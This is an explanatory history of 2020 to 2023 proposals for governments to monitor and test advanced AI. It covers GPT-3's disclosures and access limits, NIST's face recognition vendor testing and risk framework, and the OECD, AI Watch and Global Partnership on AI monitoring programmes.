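# Early proposals for governments to measure and test advanced AI, 2020 to 2023

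## What governments could see of AI in 2020, and how to compare the proposals

Between 2020 and mid-2023, researchers, public commissions, standards bodies and AI companies proposed that governments measure the progress of artificial intelligence and test AI systems themselves. The proposals differed widely, but they all started from the problem that private companies built the leading systems and officials learned about them from outside, through research papers, company announcements and occasional meetings of experts.

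Britain and the United States each set up a new public body a few months later. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 to test frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time, before and after release. The UK government's press release that day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, already named a US AI Safety Institute as a partner. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The British government wanted its institute to monitor risks but held back from regulating the development of frontier models, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

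### The information gap

Governments base much of their policy on measurements, such as tracking inflation to manage the economy and counting traffic to plan roads. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments had no systematic equivalent for AI, and that calling experts together was "too ad-hoc and slow" to make up for it. Their evidence is a handful of cases in which a technology reached the public before governments had a response, including the spread of facial recognition through private firms such as Clearview AI. These cases don't show what officials knew at the time. Clark also worked in the AI industry, previously at OpenAI and by then at Anthropic.

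The cases suggest that governments lacked two kinds of information about AI. Some of it was public, but governments were not collecting it. For example, researchers had been working on the techniques behind facial recognition for well over a decade and publishing scores. Other information was held inside companies. A statistics office could gather the public information, but getting the rest requires a company's cooperation or the legal power to demand it.

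Ritchie and colleagues find that British parliamentary inquiries in 2016 and 2018 concentrated on bias, privacy and the market power of large technology firms, and that ministers preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI at the point of use. Regulators that oversee how AI is used have little reason to examine a model before it is put to use.

In a 2023 press release, the British government said the new institute's mission was to "prevent surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Two years earlier, Whittlestone and Clark had complained that technical progress kept surprising governments. This similarity doesn't show that one text led to the other. Showing that would require a citation, a shared author or testimony from someone involved.

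### The basic terms

In May 2020, the San Francisco company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model, which is a model that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Since 2021, researchers have called models like GPT-3 *foundation models*, because a developer trains one large model on broad data and people then adapt it to many tasks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on translation, trivia questions and arithmetic. They did not train it further for these tasks, but they often showed it a few worked examples first.

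*Compute* is the processing power needed to train or run a model, or the hardware that supplies it. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is about ten years of work for a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. A reader of the GPT-3 paper could check this figure by multiplying the model's 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, and then by six operations per parameter per token. This calculation requires both the parameter count and the token count, which the paper published.

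Compute matters to a forecaster because of *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's error falls along a predictable curve as its developer adds parameters, data and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the error as "loss", a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. With ample data, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) as

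L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that the experiments supply. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The gain is steady but small: on the same formula, halving the loss would take some 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar curves hold for data and for compute, provided that a shortage of one does not hold back the others. The models behind the formula had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and when OpenAI went on to train GPT-3 the compute curve continued for another hundredfold with only small deviations. Developers still plan with such curves, which let them, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, estimate the benefit of twice as much training text before they pay for the run.

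Whittlestone and Clark saw in these laws a high-level indication of what future systems could do. The indication is only high-level because loss does not show which tasks a model can do. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten three-digit addition problems right, while the full model got 80 percent right. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full model scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance. An official who had only the loss curve could not have predicted either result.

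Finding out what a model can do requires testing it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 after seeing 32 examples of each task, while the best system trained specifically for those tasks scored 89.0. *Evaluation* is a broader term for any systematic test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has in use. For example, OpenAI's staff gave GPT-3 the names of 388 occupations and found that for 83 percent of them, it was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one. An *audit* examines a system against a stated standard or concern. In the Gender Shades project of 2018, two outside researchers found that commercial computer-vision systems did not work equally well for people of different genders and skin types. IBM updated its product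 in response.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024) identify four schools of testing in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, a comment submitted to NIST. Government laboratories practise "TEVV" (test, evaluation, verification and validation), an engineering routine for certifying that a system performs as intended. Machine-learning researchers build benchmarks. Psychologists look for the underlying traits that explain a score. People close to the AI developers usually use "evals" to mean attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Two officials could therefore both call for "evaluation" and mean quite different work.

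### GPT-3 from the outside

An official who wanted to know in the summer of 2020 what GPT-3 was and whether it posed a problem could have learned a good deal from the paper by Brown and colleagues. It gives the model's size, design and compute, the proportions of its training data, and its results on dozens of benchmarks, including failures. It also reports that OpenAI tried to remove every training passage that overlapped with its test questions, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI instead rescored the model on only the questions with no detected overlap, and most scores barely changed. The training data contained 132 puzzles from Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, so OpenAI marked that result with an asterisk.

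The disclosure is candid, but nobody could repeat the check without the training text. About a sixth of the training mix came from two collections, Books1 and Books2, which the paper describes only as "internet-based books corpora". Little of the scoring was independent, either. Some benchmarks keep their test answers private and score entries on their own servers. GPT-3 was often too large to run on these servers, so OpenAI submitted results for only three such benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, and reported development-set scores for the others.

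A second-hand source would not have helped an official much. An obvious one to consult was the AI Index (2021), a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. It illustrated GPT-3's progress with a chart adapted from OpenAI's, which averages 42 benchmarks. Brown and colleagues had warned that this average "should not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". The AI Index also states that GPT-3 trained on 570 gigabytes of text, but in the original paper that is the size of the filtered web scrape alone, one of five sources.

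The official could not simply try the model either. She could have tried its predecessor, GPT-2, because OpenAI had eventually published its full weights, the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. GPT-3 stayed on the company's machines, and outsiders reached it through an API, a service that takes in text and returns the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020), which announced the service in June, gave three reasons for the change. Sales would pay for research, the model was too large for most people to run, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. The last reason is serious, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. But the same control let OpenAI decide who could examine the model. It limited access to approved customers and uses, and it admitted what it called "a very limited number of researchers" out of tens of thousands of applicants,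 giving priority to work on fairness and representation. The announcement describes how customers and academics could get access, but does not mention a way for governments to do so.

Information about what happened next to the technology came from company statements. In September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, and that other users would keep their access. Microsoft called the licence exclusive in the headline of its own post that day, but OpenAI did not use that word in its post.

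Governments could also learn about AI from summaries of expert meetings. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a meeting on 14 October 2020 at which researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities discussed GPT-3. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. They raised open questions, including who should get access to such models and why, and what tests could qualify a model as safe or unsafe for a given use. Some thought that a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. The summary appeared in February 2021, about four months after the meeting and nine months after the GPT-3 paper. If the six-to-nine-month estimate was right, an official who waited for the summary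 would have lost most or all of the period in which few organisations had such a model.

### Five questions for comparing the proposals

The proposals that followed would have closed different parts of this gap, and the word "testing" in a title says little about which. Five questions separate them:

1. What does the examiner look at: the inputs to AI (compute, data, skilled people), a model, a product in use, or the harm that products have caused?
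2. Who does the examining?
3. What access does the examiner have?
4. Which risks is the examiner looking for?
5. What can anyone do with the result?

By analogy, a government that wants safer roads could count factories and engineers, crash a new model into a wall, inspect cars already on the road, or collect accident records. Accident records show how people really drive, but they are available only after someone is hurt. A crash test provides evidence earlier, on the narrower question of how the car holds up in a collision.

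The manufacturer could run that crash test, and it knows the car best, but it also wants the car to pass. A government laboratory or an independent institute does not have that motive, but it has to find its own engineers. Once the car is on sale, its staff can buy one from a dealer and wreck it, though they cannot read the manufacturer's internal fault reports. To test a prototype, they need the manufacturer's consent or a law that requires the manufacturer to provide one. With GPT-3, an official could not count on even a customer's access, because OpenAI chose its customers.

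A good result covers only the risk that was tested. A car that protects its driver in a frontal collision may still catch fire or roll over. A government can also respond to the same poor result in very different ways. It might publish a rating and leave buyers to judge, refuse to let the car on the market, order a recall, or only write to the manufacturer. A laboratory with excellent access but no power over sales depends on someone else to act on its results.

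Engineers can agree on a few collisions that represent the rest because they know what a car is for and roughly how it crashes. GPT-3 is harder to test this way because it accepts any text. A participant in the October meeting observed that this makes it impossible to anticipate everything the model might do. A model can therefore pass every test on the examiner's list and still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

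## The US standards institute NIST and its AI measurement programmes

Face recognition is much easier to test than GPT-3. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so an examiner who knows the answer can count a program's mistakes. The US government has run tests of this kind since the 1990s at NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce.

NIST, the federal measurement agency, calibrates instruments for other laboratories, sells them reference materials (samples whose properties it has certified) and helps industry write technical standards. It does not regulate AI. The section on AI standards in Title 15 of the U.S. Code directs NIST to support research, develop guidelines and take part in standards bodies. The section gives NIST no power to inspect or fine companies or to keep products off the market.

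Companies may cooperate with NIST partly because they risk only a poor score when they submit software to it, whereas a regulator could penalise them. The evidence that industry trusts NIST is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association called NIST's testing programme "the world's most respected evaluator" of face recognition software. The association is a trade body with an interest in the technology, and its praise could equally reflect two decades of careful testing.

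### How the Face Recognition Vendor Test works

NIST at first ran its Face Recognition Vendor Test in separate rounds, including ones in 2000, 2002, 2006 and 2013. According to NIST, the main goal of the 2013 round was to measure how far prototypes had advanced, so the programme tracked the technology's progress as well as comparing suppliers. NIST later made the test continuous, and has since split the programme in two and renamed the parts, according to *Face Technology Evaluations*.

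Developers who want NIST to test their face recognition software first sign its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). Companies, universities and research institutes can take part, but not anonymously. Each developer accepts that NIST will publish the results under the developer's name, and can withdraw without any record only before NIST receives the software. NIST promises to use the software only for the test, to protect it as confidential business information, and not to share it without written permission.

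The developer then encrypts its software and sends it to NIST as a compiled library that includes the trained parameters. A computer can run the library but people cannot easily read it, so NIST can test the whole system without learning how the developer built it. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST first checks that the software gives the same output on its machines as on the developer's. It then times the software, runs the full evaluation and publishes a report. If a program is too slow or keeps crashing, NIST stops and asks the developer for a better version.

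NIST does not show developers the test photographs. In 2018 these included visa photos, mugshots, selfies, webcam images and pictures from child exploitation cases, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Developers who had the photographs could keep adjusting an algorithm until it did well on that one collection. They could also learn about hidden photographs by submitting many versions and watching the scores, so NIST normally accepts one submission from each developer every four months. It also forbids the software to contact any outside server. If a program tries, NIST stops all of that developer's tests and deletes its reports.

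NIST reports error rates by developer and updates the comparison whenever another algorithm completes the test. Buyers can use the figures as they like. A company that quotes its own result must state that NIST does not endorse the product.

### False positives and false negatives

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. It reports a match when the score reaches a threshold that the operator sets. A *false positive* is a match between photographs of two different people, and a *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

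Which error matters more depends on the use. At a locked door, a false negative makes an employee try again, while a false positive lets a stranger in. When officials search a database for visa fraud, a false positive can lead to an innocent person's detention or deportation.

Suppose a door opens when the score is 80 or higher, and testers try the system on two groups, A and B. For each group, they compare 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people and 10,000 pairs of the same person.

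| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, score 80 or higher | 1 of 100,000 | 100 of 100,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Same person, score below 80 | 100 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 |
| False negative rate | 1% | 2% |
| All comparisons correct | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A stranger who uses the pass of an employee from the same group is 100 times as likely to get through the door if both are from group B as if both are from group A. The overall accuracy figures in the last row barely show this difference. These numbers are invented, but NIST found ratios of this size in real products.

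### The 2019 study of demographic effects

In December 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study of whether error rates differ by sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms, mostly commercial, from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited this analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

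False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and false negative rates often by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rate. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Rates were also higher for children and old people than for the middle-aged.

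The differences were not inevitable. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters, though NIST did not test this. A few developers supplied database-search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives. The Security Industry Association used this result to question claims that the technology is inherently biased. The result supports the association's point, but NIST found differences in most of the algorithms it tested, so a buyer could not assume that a given product had none.

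Because a buyer usually installs only one algorithm, NIST refused to average results across algorithms, and compared doing so to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Instead, it published more than 1,200 pages of charts, most of them covering one algorithm each. It also warned that people commonly mistook studies such as Gender Shades, which tested software that guesses a person's gender from a face, for evidence about software that recognises individuals.

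The study has limits as a model for testing AI. NIST used no surveillance video or photographs from the internet, so the results may not hold for those uses. It did not test the human reviewers who often check a system's suggestions, or try to explain why the errors occurred. NIST also could not judge which products were acceptable, because nobody had ever formally specified how large a difference was tolerable in any use of biometrics. Grother and colleagues advised system owners to measure their algorithm on their own images.

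NIST had been giving developers figures on demographic differences since 2017 in the hope that they would fix the problem, and some may have done so. But the researchers acknowledged that developers entered the test mainly to reduce false negatives overall. NIST could not order companies to change their products, but the researchers planned to report results in a way that would push developers to compete on equalising false positive rates as well.

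### A mandate for AI, and the money for it

Congress extended NIST's role from particular technologies to AI in general with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act gave NIST four tasks:

- to advance frameworks, standards and methods for AI
- to support a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems in use
- to support technical standards for trustworthy AI
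- to support standards for testing training data and applications for bias

The Act also allowed NIST to support research on audits and on benchmarks for accuracy and safety. It required NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework with other organisations within two years, but the framework could not require the use of any particular product. In August 2022, Congress also gave NIST the power to set up testbeds, which are facilities where researchers can look for the conditions under which an AI system fails or becomes vulnerable to attack.

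In a small provision for monitoring, the Act also created an advisory committee whose subjects included "progress toward artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks (*National AI Initiative Act*, 2021, AGORA archive copy). The committee had to report within a year and then at least once every three years. Monitoring again relied on meetings of experts, the method that Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow, and the law gave the committee no measurement programme of its own.

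The U.S. Code authorises 64 million dollars for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising in steps to 93.7 million for 2025. The limits for the three fiscal years that ended before November 2023 total about 212 million dollars. An authorisation only sets a limit, and Congress grants the money in separate appropriations acts, so these sums do not show what NIST spent. They also had to cover everything in the AI mandate, from data sets to international standards. The section of the Code does not specify how many people NIST should employ.

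The government's expertise appears to have been thin. NIST's *A Report to Congress* of March 2022 describes a survey of federal agencies, which found that they took very little part in writing AI standards, in some cases because they lacked the resources. At that time, NIST was still working with the federal personnel office to define an AI occupation for civil servants. Elham Tabassi, the government's coordinator for AI standards, was also chief of staff of NIST's information technology laboratory. The report lists AI evaluation among several research efforts that NIST had only recently begun.

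### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after an 18-month project. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reported that it was meant to apply to any AI technology in any sector. NIST had asked the public for information, held three workshops, and taken comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It also cited recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI.

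The framework divides an organisation's work into four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibilities and setting policies. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those harms, and "Manage" means deciding what to do about the results.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes what an organisation does under its "Measure" function. The organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it has identified, starting with the most significant, and writes down any it cannot or will not measure. It tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, in conditions similar to real use. The tests cover reliability, safety, security, privacy, bias and environmental impact, among other things. Experts who did not build the system take part in regular assessments. The organisation also keeps records of its test sets and tools, and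 checks whether its metrics work well.

A hospital that wanted a language model to summarise patients' notes, for example, could compare a sample of summaries with the originals and count the omissions and invented details. It could check whether errors were more common for some groups of patients, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model. The hospital would decide how many errors were too many, because NIST's framework sets no limit. The framework is voluntary, so the hospital would not have to run these tests or send NIST the results.

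NIST examines the software itself in the vendor test, whereas under the framework organisations examine their own systems, using methods they choose. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to a similar imbalance in the August 2022 draft and wanted the communities that AI systems affect to be "key decision-makers" rather than only be consulted. Under the final text, organisations consult these communities "as necessary", which each organisation decides according to its own tolerance for risk.

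### How ready NIST was to test frontier models

NIST's record made it an obvious candidate to test frontier models, and in 2023 the AI company Anthropic proposed that Congress give NIST more money for measuring AI. Parts of the vendor test would have worked well for language models. A government laboratory with unpublished questions would have avoided the overlap with training text that cast doubt on GPT-3's scores. Limiting repeated entries and publishing results by name would also have been useful.

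However, GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers, so anyone testing it had to send every question to the company. The vendor test's ban on contacting outside servers would have ruled out a system like this. To keep its questions secret, NIST would have needed either the model's weights or an enforceable promise from the developer not to look at or keep the questions.

Face recognition developers already send NIST their trained parameters, so receiving weights would not have been new in principle. The difficulty is the size and value of the file. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. In its 2021 agreement, NIST promised to protect software as carefully as its own confidential information, but a company whose business depended on one model would probably have asked for more protection.

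Even with full access, NIST would have had trouble scoring a language model's answers. In face recognition, government records identify the person in each photograph, so the right answer is known in advance. A language model can word a good answer in thousands of ways, or give a fluent answer with one serious mistake, so someone has to decide what counts as an error. The score also depends on how the tester phrases the question and whether she includes worked examples, which often improved GPT-3's results. NIST avoids this problem in its face recognition vendor test by forbidding the software to adapt to the images it receives.

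NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) notes a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. It lists "determining what to test" and predicting how large pre-trained models will fail among the difficulties specific to AI. It also warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks in real use. It says earlier guidance could not deal with the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The framework does not provide a test for these risks, but it suggests that later supplements, which NIST calls profiles, could cover the use of large language models.

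NIST's staff followed the research. The framework's online companion, the Playbook, cites two 2022 papers on testing language models, including one on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But NIST planned to update the Playbook frequently, so these citations don't show what its staff knew in January 2023. They also don't show whether NIST had the people and computers to use these methods.

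Frontier model developers would also have less reason to volunteer for NIST tests of dangerous abilities than face recognition companies have to enter its face recognition tests, where a good ranking helps them sell their products. A developer would want its model to score low on a test of dangerous abilities, so it would have less reason to help the testers bring out the model's full abilities. Congress had let NIST build testbeds to look for failures and vulnerabilities, but had not required developers to submit their models for testing.

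## Monitoring by the OECD, the EU's Joint Research Centre and the Global Partnership on AI

Three international programmes tracked AI through statistics, policy documents and expert groups, whereas NIST tested software in its own laboratory. The European Commission launched AI Watch in December 2018. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics and agrees policy standards, opened its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had first planned as an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel, followed in June 2020.

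The OECD, the Joint Research Centre and the Global Partnership on AI collected some of the public information about AI that governments had not been gathering systematically, though none of them tested models. Their work shows how much an official could learn from this information.

### The OECD's records of policies and skills

The OECD's observatory is a public website centred on a database of national AI policies. The OECD built the database with the European Commission, and countries update it themselves, according to the OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies*. Audrey Plonk of the OECD told VentureBeat, in *OECD on AI Policy Observatory launch*, that the aim was to put data "in the hands of people who can use it". A minister drafting an AI strategy could look up what other governments had announced, but not whether their programmes had worked.

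The site also carries statistics from the OECD and its partners. One early indicator used LinkedIn data to measure the movement of people with AI skills between countries. LinkedIn's members enter their own skills, jobs and locations. An engineer who lists machine learning as a skill and moves from Bangalore to Berlin counts as one departure from India and one arrival in Germany.

When the OECD AI Policy Observatory launched, Luxembourg, Germany and the United States had high inflows of AI talent, while India, China and Turkey had significant outflows, according to the Dutch government's launch notice, *Introducing the OECD AI Policy Observatory*. Science|Business reported in *AI talent moving fast around world, OECD database shows* that Indian specialists were the most likely in the world to have used their AI skills to get work abroad.

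A Turkish minister could take this as a warning that paying for more university places might mostly train workers for employers in other countries. But the indicator covers only people who use LinkedIn, which is more popular in some countries than in others. It also relies on how people describe their own skills, so an analyst who has taken one online course can look much like a researcher who could help to train GPT-3.

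### Estimating Europe's investment in AI

AI Watch was part of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. It was to monitor how the Commission and the EU's member states carried out their newly agreed plan to coordinate AI policies. *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) lists the subjects AI Watch covered, including companies and research institutes, robotics, AI in public services, national strategies and the technology itself.

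The plan set a target of 20 billion euros a year in AI investment, so the Commission needed to know how much Europe was already spending. Published figures disagreed, partly because their compilers defined AI differently, and no statistical office recorded AI spending separately. Nepelski and Sobolewski (2020) therefore estimated this spending in two steps in *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*.

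Nepelski and Sobolewski added up what the EU's 28 member states spent in 2018 on ten items that AI depends on, such as software, research and the pay of computing specialists. They then multiplied each item by an estimate of AI's share of it. For university teaching, they used the share of degree programmes whose descriptions contained AI keywords. For research, they used AI's share of each country's patents, and for hardware and software, AI's share of all computing and communications patents worldwide. The table groups the ten items into three categories and gives the higher of their two estimates.

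| Category | Total spending, 2018 (billion euros) | Counted as AI (billion euros) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills: specialists' pay, university teaching, company training | 631.7 | 4.8 | 0.77% |
| Research, design, brands and company organisation | 929.6 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| Hardware, software, databases and telecommunications equipment | 386.7 | 2.4 | 0.63% |
| All items | 1,948.0 | 8.4 | 0.43% |

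The lower estimate was 7.0 billion euros, so the EU had reached between 35 and 42 percent of its target. Ministers could also compare spending per person across countries. Ireland and the Nordic countries spent more than 35 euros per person, Bulgaria spent less than one, and the EU average was about 16.

One weakness of these comparisons is that Nepelski and Sobolewski applied a single worldwide AI share to hardware and software. Two countries with the same software spending therefore get the same AI figure, even if one buys payroll programs and the other buys machine learning. The patent data also end in 2016, a year before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Methods that a company keeps secret, or publishes without patenting, do not count towards AI's share. Nepelski and Sobolewski acknowledged that their assumptions were "quite strong" and that they could not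 calculate a margin of error.

Later editions show how much the estimates depended on method. In the next *AI Watch* estimate, Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski (2021) put 2019 investment at 7.9 to 9 billion euros, 39 percent more than the year before, and expected it to pass the target by 2025. A year later, Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, gave 12.7 to 16 billion for 2020, after growth of 20 to 28 percent. On those figures, 2019 investment must have been at least 9.9 billion, more than the previous edition's highest estimate, so comparing the two reports directly would count part of this revision as growth.

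### From benchmark scores to abilities

AI Watch also ran the AIcollaboratory, a public database of test results meant to show what AI investment had produced, which even accurate investment figures could not. Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020), in *AI Watch*, argued that policymakers had no way to assess what AI systems could do. Developers were competing for records on narrow benchmarks, often by using more data and computing power. It was hard to predict whether a system that did well on one task would still do well if the data changed slightly.

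The researchers wanted to measure abilities instead of tasks. A student may pass a German exam by memorising last year's answers, but would need to know German to pass a different one. Similarly, a program that scores well on one set of reading questions may not be able to understand a contract. The researchers planned to combine results from related tests to estimate broader abilities, which they could compare with those of humans and other animals. They also wanted to record how much data, computing power and time each result required, so that users could tell a better method from one that used more resources.

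They took their data from public sources such as Papers with Code, a website that listed machine-learning papers with their benchmark scores. By November 2019, the database held 6,720 results for 1,800 AI systems on 581 tasks, or fewer than four results per system. It covered less than 1 percent of the possible pairings of system and task, which is very little evidence from which to infer a general ability.

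AI Watch also rated how ready technologies were for use, on a scale NASA introduced that runs from 1 (basic research) to 9 (a product that works in normal use). Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, gave each technology several ratings, because a system can be ready for a narrow job long before it is ready for a general one. They rated language models highly for ordinary language tasks. Models that also handled images, sound and other inputs got 3 to 5, and reasoning and common sense got 1 to 3.

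The foreword states that the ratings rest on "reports in the literature and not direct testing of AI technology". For face recognition, this literature included NIST's vendor test, which gave the researchers independent measurements. Language models had no equivalent test, and the researchers cited OpenAI's own paper and later academic work to describe what GPT-3 could do. The newest papers in their discussion of language models date from 2021. Their method therefore could not give governments early warning of a model that its developer had not yet described.

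### A climate panel for AI

In June 2018, Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported that they wanted to model it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel's scientists review published research and summarise it for governments, relying on other agencies to run weather stations and satellites. An AI panel would have had plenty of papers to summarise, but most of the measurements of a model like GPT-3 came from the company that built it.

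The Government of Canada's draft *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (May 2019) committed participants to making the panel a "global point of reference" for research results and good practice. Every G7 country except the United States supported the plan that year. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). The Trump administration did not want any association with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so the founders renamed the AI panel the Global Partnership on AI.

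The partnership began with 15 members and working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported the groups, and the OECD hosted the secretariat. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chaired the responsible AI group.

The members of the Global Partnership on AI disagreed about its purpose. Its experts expected to recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that the experts should supply practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings blames this confusion for frustration among the experts and "a dearth of useful outputs". The partnership never produced regular measurements comparable to the OECD's statistics or AI Watch's investment estimates.

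### Why the three programmes did not test models

The simplest explanation for why these efforts didn't examine particular models is that their founders' goals didn't require it. The Commission wanted to know whether Europe was keeping up economically, and the OECD wanted to help countries put its AI principles into practice.

Their sources also contained very little about unreleased models. The OECD relied on countries to update its policy database. AI Watch used public statistics, patents and papers, and a steering group of member-state representatives helped check its information on national strategies.

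Money was a further obstacle, at least for the partnership. To attract members, its founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Governments also found it nearly impossible to pay into centres that belonged to Canada and France. As a result, staff left often. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least 5 to 7 million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years, and that sum would not also cover a large testing laboratory. The AIcollaboratory's researchers also worried about money, because many similar projects had closed for lack of funding or interest.

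International bodies also need agreement among governments that want different things. The OECD normally acts by consensus, so a programme to test American companies' models would have needed American support. The need for agreement probably discouraged ambitious proposals, but the dispute within the Global Partnership on AI over its mission is only indirect evidence of that.

The Joint Research Centre could have tested GPT-2 without permission because the model's weights were public, so lack of access only partly explains the absence of testing. The centre also had access to expertise through José Hernández-Orallo, a specialist in evaluating AI who worked on the AIcollaboratory. It later took on more direct work and began helping the Commission inspect the algorithms of large online platforms, which EU law requires to cooperate.

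### The case for statistical monitoring

AI Watch collected examples of AI in public services and planned to follow selected industries over several years. Desruelle and colleagues admitted that this work would be neither comprehensive nor statistically robust, but it covered systems that were already affecting people. A health minister could not learn from a test of the most capable model how many hospitals use AI, or whether they use it for anything important. Many hospitals may be running small, old programs that no frontier laboratory would think of testing.

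Common definitions are also valuable, because a government that measured only itself could choose one that made it look good. AI Watch analysed 55 policy, research and industry documents to produce a definition of AI and a list of keywords that its researchers could use in every country. With a shared method, some errors affect all countries alike and matter less in a comparison, although AI Watch's worldwide patent shares also hid some real differences.

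Researchers can also do this kind of monitoring without any company's permission. They can repeat it every year using public data, and others can check the arithmetic.

### The OECD's work since 2024

The European Commission and the OECD had already agreed to harmonise their information on national strategies, and they later developed a joint method for measuring investment. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes a September 2025 framework meant to let the EU compare itself with countries such as the United States, Britain and Japan. The OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* explains that the framework still estimates AI's share of spending from patents, university programmes and workforce statistics.

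In July 2024, the OECD announced that it would merge its AI policy work with the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership had grown from 15 to 29 members, and the combined body had 44. Brookings expected the merger to provide steadier funding and a direct route from the experts' work to policy recommendations.

Besides tracking policies and investment, the OECD has issued guidance on how countries can plan their computing capacity and set up a programme to define and track AI incidents. Incident reports, like accident records for cars, can reveal problems that testers did not think of.

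The OECD has introduced a set of AI Capability Indicators, labelled "beta", to track what AI can do. The AIcollaboratory, an earlier project of the EU's Joint Research Centre, addressed the same question. Hernández-Orallo has written for both organisations. His OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, sorts what AI systems might do into 14 abilities and reviews tests for them. He could have brought ideas from the European project to the OECD, but the chapter alone does not show that the indicators use his list.

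The OECD's website also covers a G7 reporting framework under which developers of advanced AI describe how they reduce risks. These reports could give governments some of the information held inside companies that patents and LinkedIn profiles cannot supply. But developers write the reports themselves and can decline to take part.

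## The US National Security Commission on AI and its call for new testing methods

A government that buys an AI system can ask more of the developer than one that only collects statistics, because it can refuse to pay until it gets answers. The US armed forces are a very large customer, and between 2019 and 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a public commission, worked out how the military should test AI before relying on it.

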